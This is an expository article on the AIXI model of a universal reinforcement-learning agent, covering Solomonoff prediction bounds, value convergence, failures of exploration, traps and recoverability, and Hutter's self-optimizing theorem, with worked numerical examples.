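# AIXI and the limits of what a universal agent can be proved to learn

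## AIXI and the setting in which it is defined

AIXI is a mathematical model of a general-purpose learning agent. The agent initially assumes only that some computer program could generate its surroundings. It gives every such program a prior weight, larger for shorter programs, and revises the weights by Bayes' rule as it gets evidence. At each step, it takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Marcus Hutter introduced the model in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and developed it at length in a 2005 book. He combined decision theory with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s and 1970s. Decision theory specifies what a rational agent should do once it knows the probabilities of the outcomes, and Solomonoff's theory supplies probabilities for predicting a sequence whose source is unknown. The name AIXI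 comes from "AI" and the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the universal probability distribution.

AIXI ignores limits on computation, and no real machine could run it exactly. This idealisation makes many problems easy. Jan Leike (2016) observes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that chess, Go and backgammon become trivial, because a search through the whole game tree solves them. Acting in an unknown world is still hard, because even an agent with unlimited computing power has to learn how its world works while living in it, and computation cannot replace observations the agent has never made. Most of the theorems about AIXI concern this difficulty.

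### Actions, percepts and histories

AIXI is defined within reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each time step t, the agent takes an action aₜ and then receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. Leike gives the example of a robot. Its actions move its motors and send data over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far.

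The agent and the world interact only through this exchange. This is accurate for a chess program but less so for a robot, because the robot's hardware is part of the world it acts on. Leike calls this arrangement dualistic and keeps it because the theory of agents embedded in their environment was still underdeveloped.

Most work in reinforcement learning assumes a Markov decision process, in which the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action rather than on the whole history. The latest observation, or "state", then contains everything the agent needs for a good decision, and an algorithm can learn by returning to the same state many times and comparing what follows from different actions. This approach fails in a general world for two reasons. First, observations may leave out relevant information. A shopper in a supermarket, for example, has to remember what is missing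 at home because the shelves don't show it. Second, a rich world may never present the same situation twice. Hutter had in mind a lifetime of about 2^32 steps, far fewer than the 2^65536 possible pairs of action and percept.

He therefore took the whole history as the state. This assumes nothing about the world, but it means that each state occurs at most once in the agent's life, so the agent cannot learn by averaging over repeated visits. It has to apply what it learned from one history to a different one, and AIXI does this entirely through its hypotheses about the environment.

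### Policies, environments and value

A policy maps each history to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. An environment gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of every possible history. The usual symbols are π for a policy, ν for a candidate environment and μ for the true one.

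Rewards may keep coming for ever, in which case their plain sum can be infinite. A discount function avoids this by giving each step k a weight γₖ, zero or positive, such that all the weights together have a finite sum. Let Γₜ stand for the total weight from step t onwards. The value of policy π in environment ν, after a history h that leads up to step t, is the expected discounted future reward:

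V(π, ν, h) = (1/Γₜ) × the expectation of (γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …), given h

Dividing by Γₜ keeps the value between 0 and 1. A policy is optimal in ν if no other policy has a higher value in ν after any history. The theory assumes that rewards are bounded and that the sets of actions and percepts are finite, which guarantees that an optimal policy exists.

The discount function also determines how far ahead the agent looks. For a small ε, the effective horizon is the smallest number of steps that carries all but a fraction ε of the remaining weight. An agent that plans only that far misjudges a value by at most ε. Practitioners mostly use geometric discounting, where each step's weight is the previous step's weight times a constant factor below 1. With a factor of 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the effective horizon is 459 steps, however old the agent gets. If step k instead has weight 1/k², the effective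 horizon for the same ε is about 99 times the agent's age, so an agent at step 1,000 looks about 99,000 steps ahead. The choice of discount function matters whenever an action gives up reward now to gain knowledge, because the knowledge has to make up for the lost reward within the horizon.

### From programs to a universal mixture

If the agent were given μ, the true environment, it could work out an optimal policy and would have nothing to learn. AIXI is not given μ, so Hutter's construction replaces μ with a weighted average over all candidate environments.

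The construction starts from a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can emulate any other when given the right prefix of instructions. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes this machine produce the object. A string of a million zeros has a very small K. The record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a K close to a million, since no program can do much better than list the tosses. Switching to another universal machine changes K by at most a constant that is the same for all objects, but the change matters more for AIXI than this bound suggests.

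AIXI's environment class contains every environment whose probabilities are lower semicomputable, which means that some program can print increasing lower bounds that converge to the probability of a given sequence of percepts, without indicating how close they are. The class includes all environments with computable probabilities. Hutter used the wider class because a program can list all of its members, whereas no program can list exactly the computable ones. The list includes environments that at some point stop producing percepts, and no general method can identify and remove them. Their probabilities for the next percept sum to less than one, so the theory has to allow such distributions, which are called semimeasures. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, mention two interpretations of the missing probability, as the chance that the environment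 ends or that the agent dies, and add that the choice between them does not matter.

Each environment ν now receives the prior weight w(ν) = 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is the complexity of its position in the list. Every additional bit halves the weight. An environment of 10 bits weighs 1/1,024 and one of 20 bits about a millionth. All the weights are positive and their sum is at most one. The weighted average of the whole class is the universal mixture:

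ξ(percepts, given actions) = the sum over all ν of 2^−K(ν) × ν(percepts, given actions)

A second definition of ξ is the probability that the universal machine prints the given percepts when it receives the agent's actions and runs a program chosen by fair coin tosses. A particular program of length l has probability 2^−l, so short programs that print the percepts contribute most. Hutter showed that the two definitions agree up to a constant factor.

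Every environment has a positive weight in the sum, so the probability that ξ gives to a run of percepts is at least w(ν) times the probability that ν gives to it. This property is called *dominance*, and *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) identifies it as the key to Solomonoff's convergence theorems. If the true environment has a complexity of 100 bits, for example, the probability it gives to the percepts of the agent's entire life is at most 2^100 times the probability that ξ gives to them. This bound is huge but finite, and the ratio would eventually exceed it if ξ's predictions stayed wrong for ever.

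As percepts arrive, Bayes' rule turns the prior weights into posterior weights:

w(ν, given the history) = w(ν) × ν(percepts, given actions) / ξ(percepts, given actions)

Environments that gave a high probability to what happened gain weight, and any environment that ruled it out drops to zero weight. These probabilities are conditioned on the agent's actions, so the actions are not evidence about which environment the agent is in.

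AIXI is the policy with the highest value in ξ. Where several actions tie for first place, the definition permits any of them. For an agent with a fixed lifetime and no discounting within it, a recursion gives the choice:

worth of action a after history h = the sum over percepts e of ξ(e, given h and a) × (the reward in e + the worth of the best next action after h, a and e)

AIXI calculates the value of its actions backwards from the last step of its life. It chooses each action after seeing the latest percept, so its plan can branch depending on what it observes. An action's value therefore includes the benefit of what the agent learns from it, and the formula needs no separate bonus for exploration.

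### An example with two environments

Suppose the class has only two environments, A and B, and the agent acts for two steps. At each step it can wait, which gives a reward of 0.45 in both environments, or pull a lever, which gives a reward of either 1 or 0. The lever gives 1 with probability 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B. Let the shortest program for A be one bit longer than the shortest program for B. Then A has half the weight of B, and the prior weights after rescaling are 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B.

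One pull has an expected reward of 1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.2 = 0.4. That is 0.05 less than waiting gives, so an agent with only one step left would wait.

With two steps, the agent should pull first, even though waiting has a higher expected reward on that step. If the first pull produces a reward, the posterior weight of A rises from 1/3 to (1/3 × 0.8) / 0.4 = 2/3. A second pull then has an expected reward of 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the agent pulls again. If the first pull produces no reward, the weight of A falls to (1/3 × 0.2) / 0.6 = 1/9. Another pull would then have an expected reward of only about 0.27, so the agent waits. The total expected reward of this plan is 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.91, compared with 0.90 for waiting twice. Waiting first and then pulling would yield 0.85, because the agent learns nothing by waiting. Compared with waiting twice, pulling first lowers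 the expected reward by 0.05 on the first step but raises it by 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.45) = 0.06 on the second.

A small change to the prior removes this narrow margin. If the program for A were two bits longer than the program for B, the weights would be 1/5 and 4/5, and the same plan would yield 0.786, so the agent would wait at both steps. Its weights would never change, even if A were the true environment. A long enough lifetime would make the pull worthwhile again, because an early discovery increases the reward at every later step.

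### What the model was meant to be

In 2000, Hutter claimed that his model formally solves the problem of an agent with an unknown goal in an unknown environment, and he offered "strong arguments" that it is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. By a formal solution he meant a rigorous definition that uniquely specifies the agent, and he said its major drawback was that it is incomputable. He also conceded that it was difficult to prove rigorously that the model is optimal, or even to say in what sense. Much of the later literature is an attempt to settle whether, and in what sense, it is optimal.

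Researchers present AIXI as a theoretical model rather than a design to build from. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes it as "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm", but claims that it would learn any learnable task. Leike goes further and treats AIXI as only descriptive, an abstraction of some future powerful system that omits the details of learning and approximation. He saw no case for building AI that way because neural networks already easily outperformed approximations of AIXI. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) still calls AIXI a useful theoretical model of powerful goal-driven AI.

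An ideal of this kind is only as good as what one can prove about it, and that depends on what "learning" means.

### Realizability, regret and learnable classes

Nearly every positive result about AIXI assumes realizability, meaning that the true environment belongs to the agent's hypothesis class. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) states that Bayesian agents such as AIXI typically function well only under this condition. If no hypothesis in the class is true, Bayes' rule still shifts weight towards the hypotheses that have predicted best so far, but dominance gives no guarantee, because the mixture assigns no weight to the true environment.

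The assumption looks mild for a class as large as AIXI's. Leike points out that quantum mechanics and general relativity, in their current form, are computable theories, and that a physical system of finite volume and energy holds a finite amount of information. One exception is a world that contains a second AIXI. AIXI is not lower semicomputable, so such a world falls outside the class and neither agent has it among its hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives this as a reason to widen the class.

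Regret measures how much an agent loses by not knowing its environment. Over the first m steps, it is the highest expected total reward that any policy could have collected in the true environment, minus the agent's expected total. In the lever example, if A is true and the agent has a long life rather than two steps, an agent that always waits loses 0.8 − 0.45 = 0.35 per step compared with one that always pulls. Its regret grows in proportion to time, reaching 350 after 1,000 steps and 3,500 after 10,000. If the agent waits less and less often, its regret may still grow, but more slowly than time, and the average loss per step goes to zero. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses this condition, called sublinear regret, to define exactly what it means for an agent to learn its environment.

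A class of environments is learnable if a single agent has sublinear regret in every member. If the agent could differ between environments, every class would be learnable, because the optimal policy for an environment has no regret there, though it may do terribly in others. Multi-armed bandits, environments where each reward depends only on the latest action, are a learnable class because standard algorithms achieve sublinear regret in all of them.

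### Three kinds of guarantee

Theorems about general agents promise quite different things, and the word "optimal" appears in most of them.

AIXI is optimal *on average under its prior*. No other policy has a higher expected value when one averages over the class with the weights 2^−K(ν). This holds by construction, and Bayes-optimal is the usual word for it. The same average, read as a score, is the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, on which AIXI reaches the upper bound by definition, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes. The guarantee makes no claim about any single environment. The two-step lever problem shows how little it may amount to in a particular case:

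| Policy | Expected total in A | Expected total in B | Average under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait twice | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Pull, then follow the evidence | 1.53 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Best policy for that environment | 1.60 | 0.90 | not available to an agent that does not know which is true |

The Bayes-optimal plan gives up a third of the attainable reward in B, which the agent considers twice as likely as A, for a large gain in A. This is a sound decision given the prior. But we can learn little from the average about how the agent will do in the actual world, and even less if we have no particular reason to trust the weights.

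A second kind of theorem establishes optimality in the limit in every environment of the class. A policy is asymptotically optimal if, whichever of these environments is the true one, the gap between the highest value achievable from the current history and the policy's own value from that history shrinks to zero over time. Kim and Lee use a slightly weaker version, in which the gap must, with probability one, eventually stay no larger than a chosen ε. Such guarantees are an advance because they do not depend on an average over environments, but they set no time limit, so an agent that makes serious mistakes for a billion steps may still satisfy them. They also ignore damage the agent has already done, because the comparison always starts from the current history. If an early mistake has put most of the reward permanently out of reach, the optimal value from that point is low as well, and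 the agent can match it easily. Regret counts that loss, because it compares the agent with the best policy from the first step.

The most useful guarantee in practice is near-optimality after a stated number of steps. Leike gives a "probably approximately correct" version: for any chosen tolerance ε and failure probability δ, there is a known time after which the agent's value stays less than ε below optimal with probability greater than 1 − δ. A related guarantee bounds the total number of steps at which the agent is more than ε short of optimal. A regret bound with an explicit formula is similarly useful. Such results exist for Markov decision processes with finitely many states, and the bounds depend on the number of states or of possible transitions between them. An agent that treats each history as a state has infinitely many states, so these formulas give no useful bound for it. Leike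 judges that concrete guarantees of this kind are "likely impossible" for the class of all computable environments.

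## What AIXI is sure to learn: predictions about its own course of action

AIXI predicts with the universal mixture ξ, whose total prediction error has an explicit limit in every computable environment. No comparable formula states how soon AIXI will act well in an arbitrary computable environment. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* reports that Solomonoff published the first version of the limit 14 years after his theory of induction. That version applies to a predictor that watches a sequence without influencing it, but much of it carries over to an agent that acts.

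### The prediction bound

At each step, the predictor gives a probability to every possible next symbol. Its log loss for that step is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the symbol that occurs. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 1/2 and 6.9 for 1/1,000. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step, so the total log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the whole sequence.

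Dominance compares exactly these whole-sequence probabilities. For every sequence x,

ξ(x) ≥ 2^−K(μ) × μ(x)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

(−ln ξ(x)) − (−ln μ(x)) ≤ K(μ) × ln 2

The left-hand side is the excess loss of ξ, meaning its log loss minus that of a predictor that knows the true environment μ. The right-hand side does not depend on the length of the sequence, so it bounds the total over all time. The expected excess loss at each step is at least zero, because no forecast does better on average than the true probabilities. The expected excess loss still to come therefore shrinks towards zero.

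If the shortest program for μ is 1,000 bits long, the total excess is at most 1,000 × 0.693 = 693 nats, the unit of log loss when logarithms are natural. Over a million steps, this averages less than 0.0007 nats per step. The expected sum of the squared differences between the probabilities of ξ and μ is also at most 693. Solomonoff's original result was a bound of this form. If the symbols are 0 and 1, a forecast that is off by 0.1 adds 0.02 to this sum, so the expected number of steps at which ξ is off by 0.1 or more is at most about 35,000.

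The bound is simplest for a deterministic sequence of zeros and ones. Suppose the predictor always predicts the symbol that is more probable under ξ. Whenever it is wrong, ξ gave the true symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so each error at least halves the probability that ξ gives to the true sequence. Dominance keeps that probability above 2^−1,000, so the predictor makes at most 1,000 errors, however long it runs. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) explain in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* that one should not expect a better bound in general, because each step reveals at most one bit about the environment.

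### When the errors come and what they cost

The bound limits the total loss but doesn't determine when the losses occur. For simpler problems, such as estimating the bias of a coin, the typical error after n observations is proportional to 1/√n. Chernov and colleagues note that for a class as wide as Solomonoff's, no useful estimate of this kind can be given for the error at a particular time.

One example is a sequence of l zeros followed by ones forever. After a long run of zeros, ξ assigns nearly all the probability to another zero and about 2^−K(l) or less to a one. If l is a number near a billion with no pattern in its digits, K(l) is about 30 bits, so the predictor loses about 21 nats in one step after a billion steps of almost perfect forecasts. Changes at simpler numbers cause smaller losses, but after any step t there is a later number with a short description, and a program that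 breaks the pattern there still has a noticeable weight. Leike therefore describes the convergence as both fast and slow. The total error is small, but the probability that ξ assigns to a wrong symbol falls to zero more slowly than any computable function that goes to zero.

In other cases the bound is far too pessimistic. Chernov and colleagues consider a sequence that endlessly repeats one random image of 512 × 512 pixels. Describing the image takes about 6.3 million bits, so Solomonoff's bound would permit millions of errors, although any sensible predictor would learn the pattern after a few repetitions. They proved another bound on future losses, which depends on the number of bits needed to describe μ to someone who already has the observations so far, plus the complexity of the number of observations. After the first image, this bound is a constant independent of the image's size.

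Errors also differ in their consequences. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the example of share prices, where a forecast that is wrong by a fraction of a cent may still be useful and one that is wrong by several dollars may be very costly. To allow for this, let every prediction incur a loss between 0 and 1, where 1 is the worst possible, and let the predictor choose whatever minimises its expected loss. Write L(ξ) for the expected total loss of a predictor that relies on ξ, and L(μ) for that of one that knows the truth. Then

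√L(ξ) − √L(μ) ≤ √(2 × K(μ) × ln 2)

For 1,000 bits, the right-hand side is about 37.2. If the informed predictor loses nothing, the predictor that uses ξ loses at most 1,386. If the informed predictor loses a million, the other loses at most 7.6% more, and at 100 million it loses at most 0.75% more. Leike shows that for prediction errors on binary sequences, the large absolute gaps arise only when the true odds are close to even. If the true probabilities always differ from 1/2 by at least 0.1, the predictor that uses ξ makes at most about 6,900 more errors in expectation than the informed one.

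This is a strong result for someone who makes many predictions with modest stakes. It is less reassuring when a few predictions matter far more than the rest, because the bound allows the errors to fall on exactly those predictions.

### Changing the universal machine

The bound depends on K(μ), and K depends on the universal machine. If a program of c bits makes a new machine imitate the old one, then every old program also runs on the new machine with those c bits in front. By this argument, known as the *invariance theorem*, no environment's complexity rises by more than c bits, so the prediction bound rises by at most c × ln 2. If c is 10,000 bits, the limit for our environment of 1,000 bits rises from 693 nats to at most 7,625, and it still holds over all time. Solomonoff's method therefore predicts well in the long run on any universal machine.

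The theorem may not help a predictor with a limited lifetime. Leike and Hutter point out that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than the predictor's lifetime of m steps, the theorem does not guarantee fewer than m errors. Even a predictor that is always wrong makes only m errors in m steps.

A badly chosen machine can cause such a failure for every sequence at once. Suppose a machine first reads m random bits, then runs an ordinary program and flips the program's nth output symbol whenever the nth random bit is 1. This machine is universal, because a prefix of m zeros leaves the output unchanged. But the random flips make all sequences of m symbols equally likely under its mixture. The predictor therefore gives each of the first m symbols even odds, whatever it has seen, and begins to learn only at step m + 1. If m is a trillion, the invariance theorem still holds, but the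 predictor does no better than chance for a trillion steps. A guarantee for a finite time therefore requires some reason to believe that the true environment has a short program on the machine in use.

The bound also requires the predictor to use ξ exactly. No computer can do this, because every computable predictor keeps getting some computable sequence wrong. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) examined how much of the guarantee still holds for a predictor that is only close to ξ. They measured closeness by η, the predictor's expected extra log loss compared with ξ on sequences drawn from ξ. In the worst case, the predictor's total squared error in environment μ is of the order of K(μ) + η × 2^K(μ), and they showed that this bound cannot be improved in general.

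Their proof worsens predictions where doing so adds the least expected error under ξ. For example, if the opening of a sequence has a probability of one in a million under ξ, replacing the next 10,000 predictions with coin tosses adds at most 10,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.01 bits of expected error, because the opening hardly ever occurs. But in the environment that produces this sequence, the opening is certain and all 10,000 predictions are worthless. Averaged over environments with the prior weights, the extra error is only of order η. Li and Teng suggest that this difference between the average and a single environment helps explain why language models can score well on average and still do badly on rare tasks.

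### From predicting percepts to estimating value

Unlike a pure predictor, AIXI influences what it observes through its actions, but the derivation still works once its policy is fixed. The probability of a history is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the percepts. The action probabilities are the same whether the environment is ξ or μ, so they cancel, and dominance holds for whole histories with the same factor 2^−K(μ). The agent's total excess log loss on the percepts it actually receives is again at most K(μ) × ln 2. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) accordingly states that AIXI's mixture converges rapidly to any computable environment.

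Rewards are part of the percepts, so the agent also learns to predict its rewards. To estimate the value of its policy, however, it has to forecast the whole discounted future, and tiny errors at each step might add up over a long horizon. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 excludes this. Dominance implies that, with probability one, ξ and μ come to agree on the probability of every future event, however distant, and that the largest disagreement over any event goes to zero. The normalised future reward always lies between 0 and 1, so its expected values under ξ and μ cannot differ by more than this largest disagreement. For any policy π that the agent follows, and for any μ in the class,

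V(π, ξ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0 as the history h grows

with probability one. This result is called *on-policy value convergence*. Hutter proved a version for Bayesian mixtures as Theorem 5.36 of his 2005 book, in which the gap goes to zero on average over histories. Leike strengthened this to convergence with probability one and extended it to several other learning methods. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) restates the theorem for a different environment class, one that contains its own Bayesian mixture. The true environment needs a positive prior weight there too.

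The theorem gives no bound on when the estimate becomes accurate. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes it as somewhat surprising that convergence holds even for an unbounded horizon, and notes that convergence can be slow. The paper states only an expectation that convergence will be reasonably fast if the horizon grows slowly.

An agent can estimate its value accurately even when that value is very low. Chernov and colleagues describe a predictor that has to guess an unknown symbol and learns only whether each guess was right. With 2^20 possible symbols, it may fail about a million times, on the order of 2^K(μ) rather than K(μ), and earn almost nothing during those steps. These failures do not violate the prediction bound. If the agent considers all the symbols equally likely at the start, it expects nearly every guess to fail, and its total log loss by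 the time it finds the symbol is only 20 × ln 2, or about 14 nats.

### Actions the agent never tries

On-policy value convergence covers only the policy the agent follows. An agent that takes one action never sees the percept that another action would have produced. A weather forecaster, by contrast, finds out whether it rains regardless of the forecast, and so can learn from a wrong one.

A bandit with two actions, or "arms", is enough to show the consequence. The left arm gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The agent has two hypotheses, which differ only in the right arm's reward, always 0.9 in the generous environment and always 0 in the stingy one. Suppose the shortest program for the generous environment is seven bits longer than the shortest for the stingy one. The normalized prior weights are then 1/129 for the generous environment and 128/129 for the stingy one. The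 agent lives forever and discounts rewards geometrically with a factor of 0.99.

If it always pulls the left arm, its value is 0.5. A single pull of the right arm would reveal which environment it is in. In the generous one, it would keep pulling that arm and have a value of 0.9. In the stingy one, it would get nothing for one step and then return to the left arm, for a value of 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. The expected value of the experiment is

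1/129 × 0.9 + 128/129 × 0.495 = 0.498

This is slightly less than 0.5, so the Bayes-optimal agent pulls the left arm. The result cannot change the agent's weights, because both hypotheses assigned it the same probability. The agent therefore faces the same calculation at every step and never pulls the right arm.

Suppose the environment is generous. The agent predicts the left arm perfectly from the first step, so its excess log loss stays at zero. It also correctly estimates its own value as 0.5. But it expects an average reward of 0.007 from the right arm, when the true average is 0.9, and it never corrects this error. Its regret grows by 0.4 at every step, although bandits are a learnable class. As in the lever example, the outcome depends on one bit in the prior. If the difference were six bits instead of seven, the experiment would be worth 0.501 and the agent would try it.

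*AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of such agents, explains that a Bayesian agent generally reaches a point where it judges its current policy good enough and further exploration not worth the expected loss of reward. AIXI has far more than two hypotheses, but Leike and Hutter show that we cannot conclude that AIXI succeeds in every bandit problem without further assumptions about the universal machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recounts that some priors even keep AIXI on a given suboptimal policy indefinitely.

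To know that its policy is the best available, an agent also needs accurate estimates for the alternatives, which are *off-policy* knowledge. Leike notes that sufficient exploration would provide this knowledge, because an action the agent keeps taking from time to time is part of its policy, so the convergence theorem applies to it.

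## Irreversible mistakes and why no agent can learn every environment

In the bandit example, the agent could have corrected its error by pulling the right arm once and accepting a single poor reward. Other experiments lose the agent far more reward. An action is a *trap* if it permanently prevents the agent from getting much of the attainable reward. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a survey of what one can prove about learning agents, gives death as the most notable real example. Two environments are enough to prove that traps limit what any agent can learn.

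### The two-environment proof

Call the environments μ₁ and μ₂. In both, the agent chooses between actions A and B at the first step, and its later actions have no effect. In μ₁, A leads to a reward of 1 at every step, and B leads to a reward of 0 at every step. In μ₂, the rewards are swapped.

Take any agent, and let p be the probability that it chooses A. The agent has not received any percept yet, so p is the same in both environments. Over T steps, the best policy for either environment collects a total reward of T. The agent's expected total is pT in μ₁ and (1−p)T in μ₂, so

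regret in μ₁ = (1−p)T

regret in μ₂ = pT

The two regrets add up to T, so the larger one is at least T/2, which is 500 after 1,000 steps and 5,000 after 10,000. To learn both environments, the agent would need both regrets to grow more slowly than T, which is impossible because their sum is T. Choosing by a fair coin toss makes the two regrets equal, but each still grows in proportion to T. Neither unlimited computing power nor knowing T in advance helps.

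A program of a few lines can generate either environment, so both belong to the class of all computable environments. An agent that learned the whole class would also learn this pair. Therefore no agent can learn this class, or the slightly wider one that AIXI uses.

Adding a safe action does not change the conclusion. Suppose a third action, C, gives a reward of 0.5 forever in both environments. An agent that chooses C avoids the worst outcome, but its regret is T/2 in each environment.

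Earlier experience does not remove the problem either. Suppose the agent lives safely for a million steps and then reaches two doors, one with a sign that reads "safe". If every sign in the class were accurate, the agent could learn to follow them. But the class of all computable environments also contains one with the same first million steps and a false sign on the last door. For any finite history, the class contains two environments that could have produced it but differ in which next action is the trap. An agent may have good reason to think one of them far more probable, but no policy does well in both.

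The survey also states a theorem that a countable class of environments is learnable if every finite subset of it is learnable. So any unlearnable countable class has a finite subset that no agent can learn.

### A limit of the class rather than of AIXI

The proof does not use priors, programs or Bayes' rule, so it applies equally to AIXI, a neural network and a person. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) attribute linear worst-case regret to general environment classes themselves, because an agent can fall into a trap and not recover.

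AIXI chooses by comparing the prior weights of μ₁ and μ₂. If μ₁ has a weight of 1/3 and μ₂ has 2/3, it chooses B and expects an average reward of 2/3 per step, the highest any policy can achieve under those weights. But if μ₁ is the true environment, AIXI receives no reward for the rest of its life. An agent with the opposite weights would do perfectly in μ₁ and receive no reward in μ₂.

If AIXI stays with the worse arm of a bandit forever, it fails at something other agents can do, because bandits are learnable. In μ₁ and μ₂, however, every agent that does better in one environment does correspondingly worse in the other, so the non-learnability of the full class is not a weakness of AIXI in particular. The proof shows only that no agent can have a guarantee for every world, and an agent may still do well in the world it actually inhabits.

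Whether an action counts as a trap also depends on how one divides the possibilities into environments. Suppose a single environment replaces the pair and tosses a fair coin, out of the agent's sight, to decide whether A or B is the good action. Every policy then has an expected reward of 1/2 per step, so regret is zero and the class containing only this environment is learnable. An agent that gave μ₁ and μ₂ equal weight would face the same gamble, but its regret would differ because regret compares the agent with the best policy for the true environment. That policy can depend on whether μ₁ or μ₂ is true, but not on how the hidden coin lands.

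### Recoverability

If traps prevent learning, a natural remedy is to consider only environments without them. Leike and colleagues define a condition for this, called *recoverability*. Write V*(ν, h) for the highest value that any policy can achieve in environment ν from history h onwards, and π* for the optimal policy in ν. The environment is recoverable if

the largest gap, over all policies π, between the expected V*(ν, h) after following π* and the expected V*(ν, h) after following π → 0 as t → ∞

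where h is the history before step t. The definition compares two agents in the same environment. One behaves optimally from the start. The other follows some policy π, possibly the worst there is, for t − 1 steps and then switches to the optimal policy. In a recoverable environment, the late starter's prospects eventually become almost as good as those of the agent that never made a mistake. In μ₁, an agent that began with B can expect 0 from then on and one that began with A can expect 1. The gap stays at 1 for ever, so μ₁ is not recoverable.

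The definition counts only the reward that the agent can still obtain, not reward it has already lost. It also excludes losses that no policy could have prevented. If the environment stops giving any reward after a billion steps whatever the agent does, both agents get nothing from then on and the gap is zero.

Recoverability is weaker than ergodicity, the condition that much of the theory of Markov decision processes relies on. Leike and colleagues describe an ergodic process as one that returns to a starting state regardless of the agent's policy. If an environment contains a pit with a ladder, an agent that sits at the bottom never gets out, so the environment is not ergodic. It can still be recoverable, because an agent that switches to the optimal policy climbs the ladder.

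How much value an agent loses while recovering from a mistake depends on the effective horizon. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step in its home room, and one wrong turn leaves it 100 unrewarded steps from home. The following table gives the share of the attainable value that the agent loses on the walk back at three ages, for three ways of weighting step k.

| Age at the mistake | Weight 0.99^k | Weight e^−√k / √k | Weight 1/k² |
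|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 63% | 79% | 9% |
| 10,000 steps | 63% | 39% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 steps | 63% | 5% | 0.01% |

Under geometric discounting, the walk always takes up the same share of the agent's future, so the loss it causes never shrinks. For the loss to shrink, the environment would have to allow faster and faster recovery as the agent aged. Some environments, such as bandits, meet this condition because earlier pulls don't affect later rewards, which leaves nothing to recover from. Environments with fixed distances between their states generally don't meet it.

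If the horizon grows without limit, any fixed delay eventually becomes negligible. Leike and colleagues state a general version of this result for environments with finitely many states, which the agent may observe only in part. Such an environment is recoverable if the horizon grows and the environment is *weakly communicating*. Roughly, this means that the agent can get from any state to any other, except for states that it eventually leaves for good whatever it does.

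The horizon can also grow too fast. Leike and colleagues prove that an agent whose expected value converges to the optimum has sublinear regret if the environment is recoverable, the discount weights are positive and decreasing, and the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. They use this result to show that Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from its posterior, has sublinear regret. The weights 1/k² don't meet the last condition, because their horizon is a fixed multiple of the agent's age. An agent might then repeatedly explore for a constant fraction of its horizon, and each time lose a constant fraction of all the reward it could have collected so far. The weights e^−√k / √k meet the condition. For ε = 0.01, their horizon is about 940 steps at age 10,000 and about 9,200 at age one million.

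Without recoverability, regret can grow linearly even for an agent that knows the true environment. Suppose its first action is a permanent choice between a reward of 1 per step for 500 steps, with nothing afterwards, and a reward of 0.5 per step for ever. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first option has a value of 0.993 and the second a value of 0.5, so the optimal discounted policy takes the first. Regret does not discount later rewards, and after 10,000 steps the agent has collected 500 when it could have had 5,000. Since the agent already knows the environment, its loss comes from valuing the near future too highly when it made a choice that it could not reverse.

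### The self-optimizing theorem

Hutter called a policy *self-optimizing* for a class of environments if its average reward converges to the best achievable average in every environment of the class. He proved in 2002 that if any policy is self-optimizing for a class, the Bayes-optimal policy is too, for every prior that gives each environment in the class a positive weight.

A short derivation explains why, for an agent that knows its lifetime of m steps and does not discount. Let "learner" be a policy with sublinear regret throughout the class, and "Bayes" the Bayes-optimal policy for that lifetime. Write R(π, ν) for the regret of π in ν over the m steps. Then, for the true environment μ,

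w(μ) × R(Bayes, μ) / m ≤ the sum over all ν of w(ν) × R(Bayes, ν) / m ≤ the sum over all ν of w(ν) × R(learner, ν) / m

The first inequality holds because regret is never negative, so the term for μ cannot exceed the whole sum. The second holds because the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected reward under the prior, and therefore the lowest expected regret. The last sum goes to zero as m grows, because the learner's average regret goes to zero in each environment and the weights have a finite total. Dividing by w(μ), which is fixed and positive, shows that the Bayes-optimal agent's average regret in μ also goes to zero. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a similar theorem for discounted rewards, where the discount factor approaches 1 instead of the lifetime approaching infinity.

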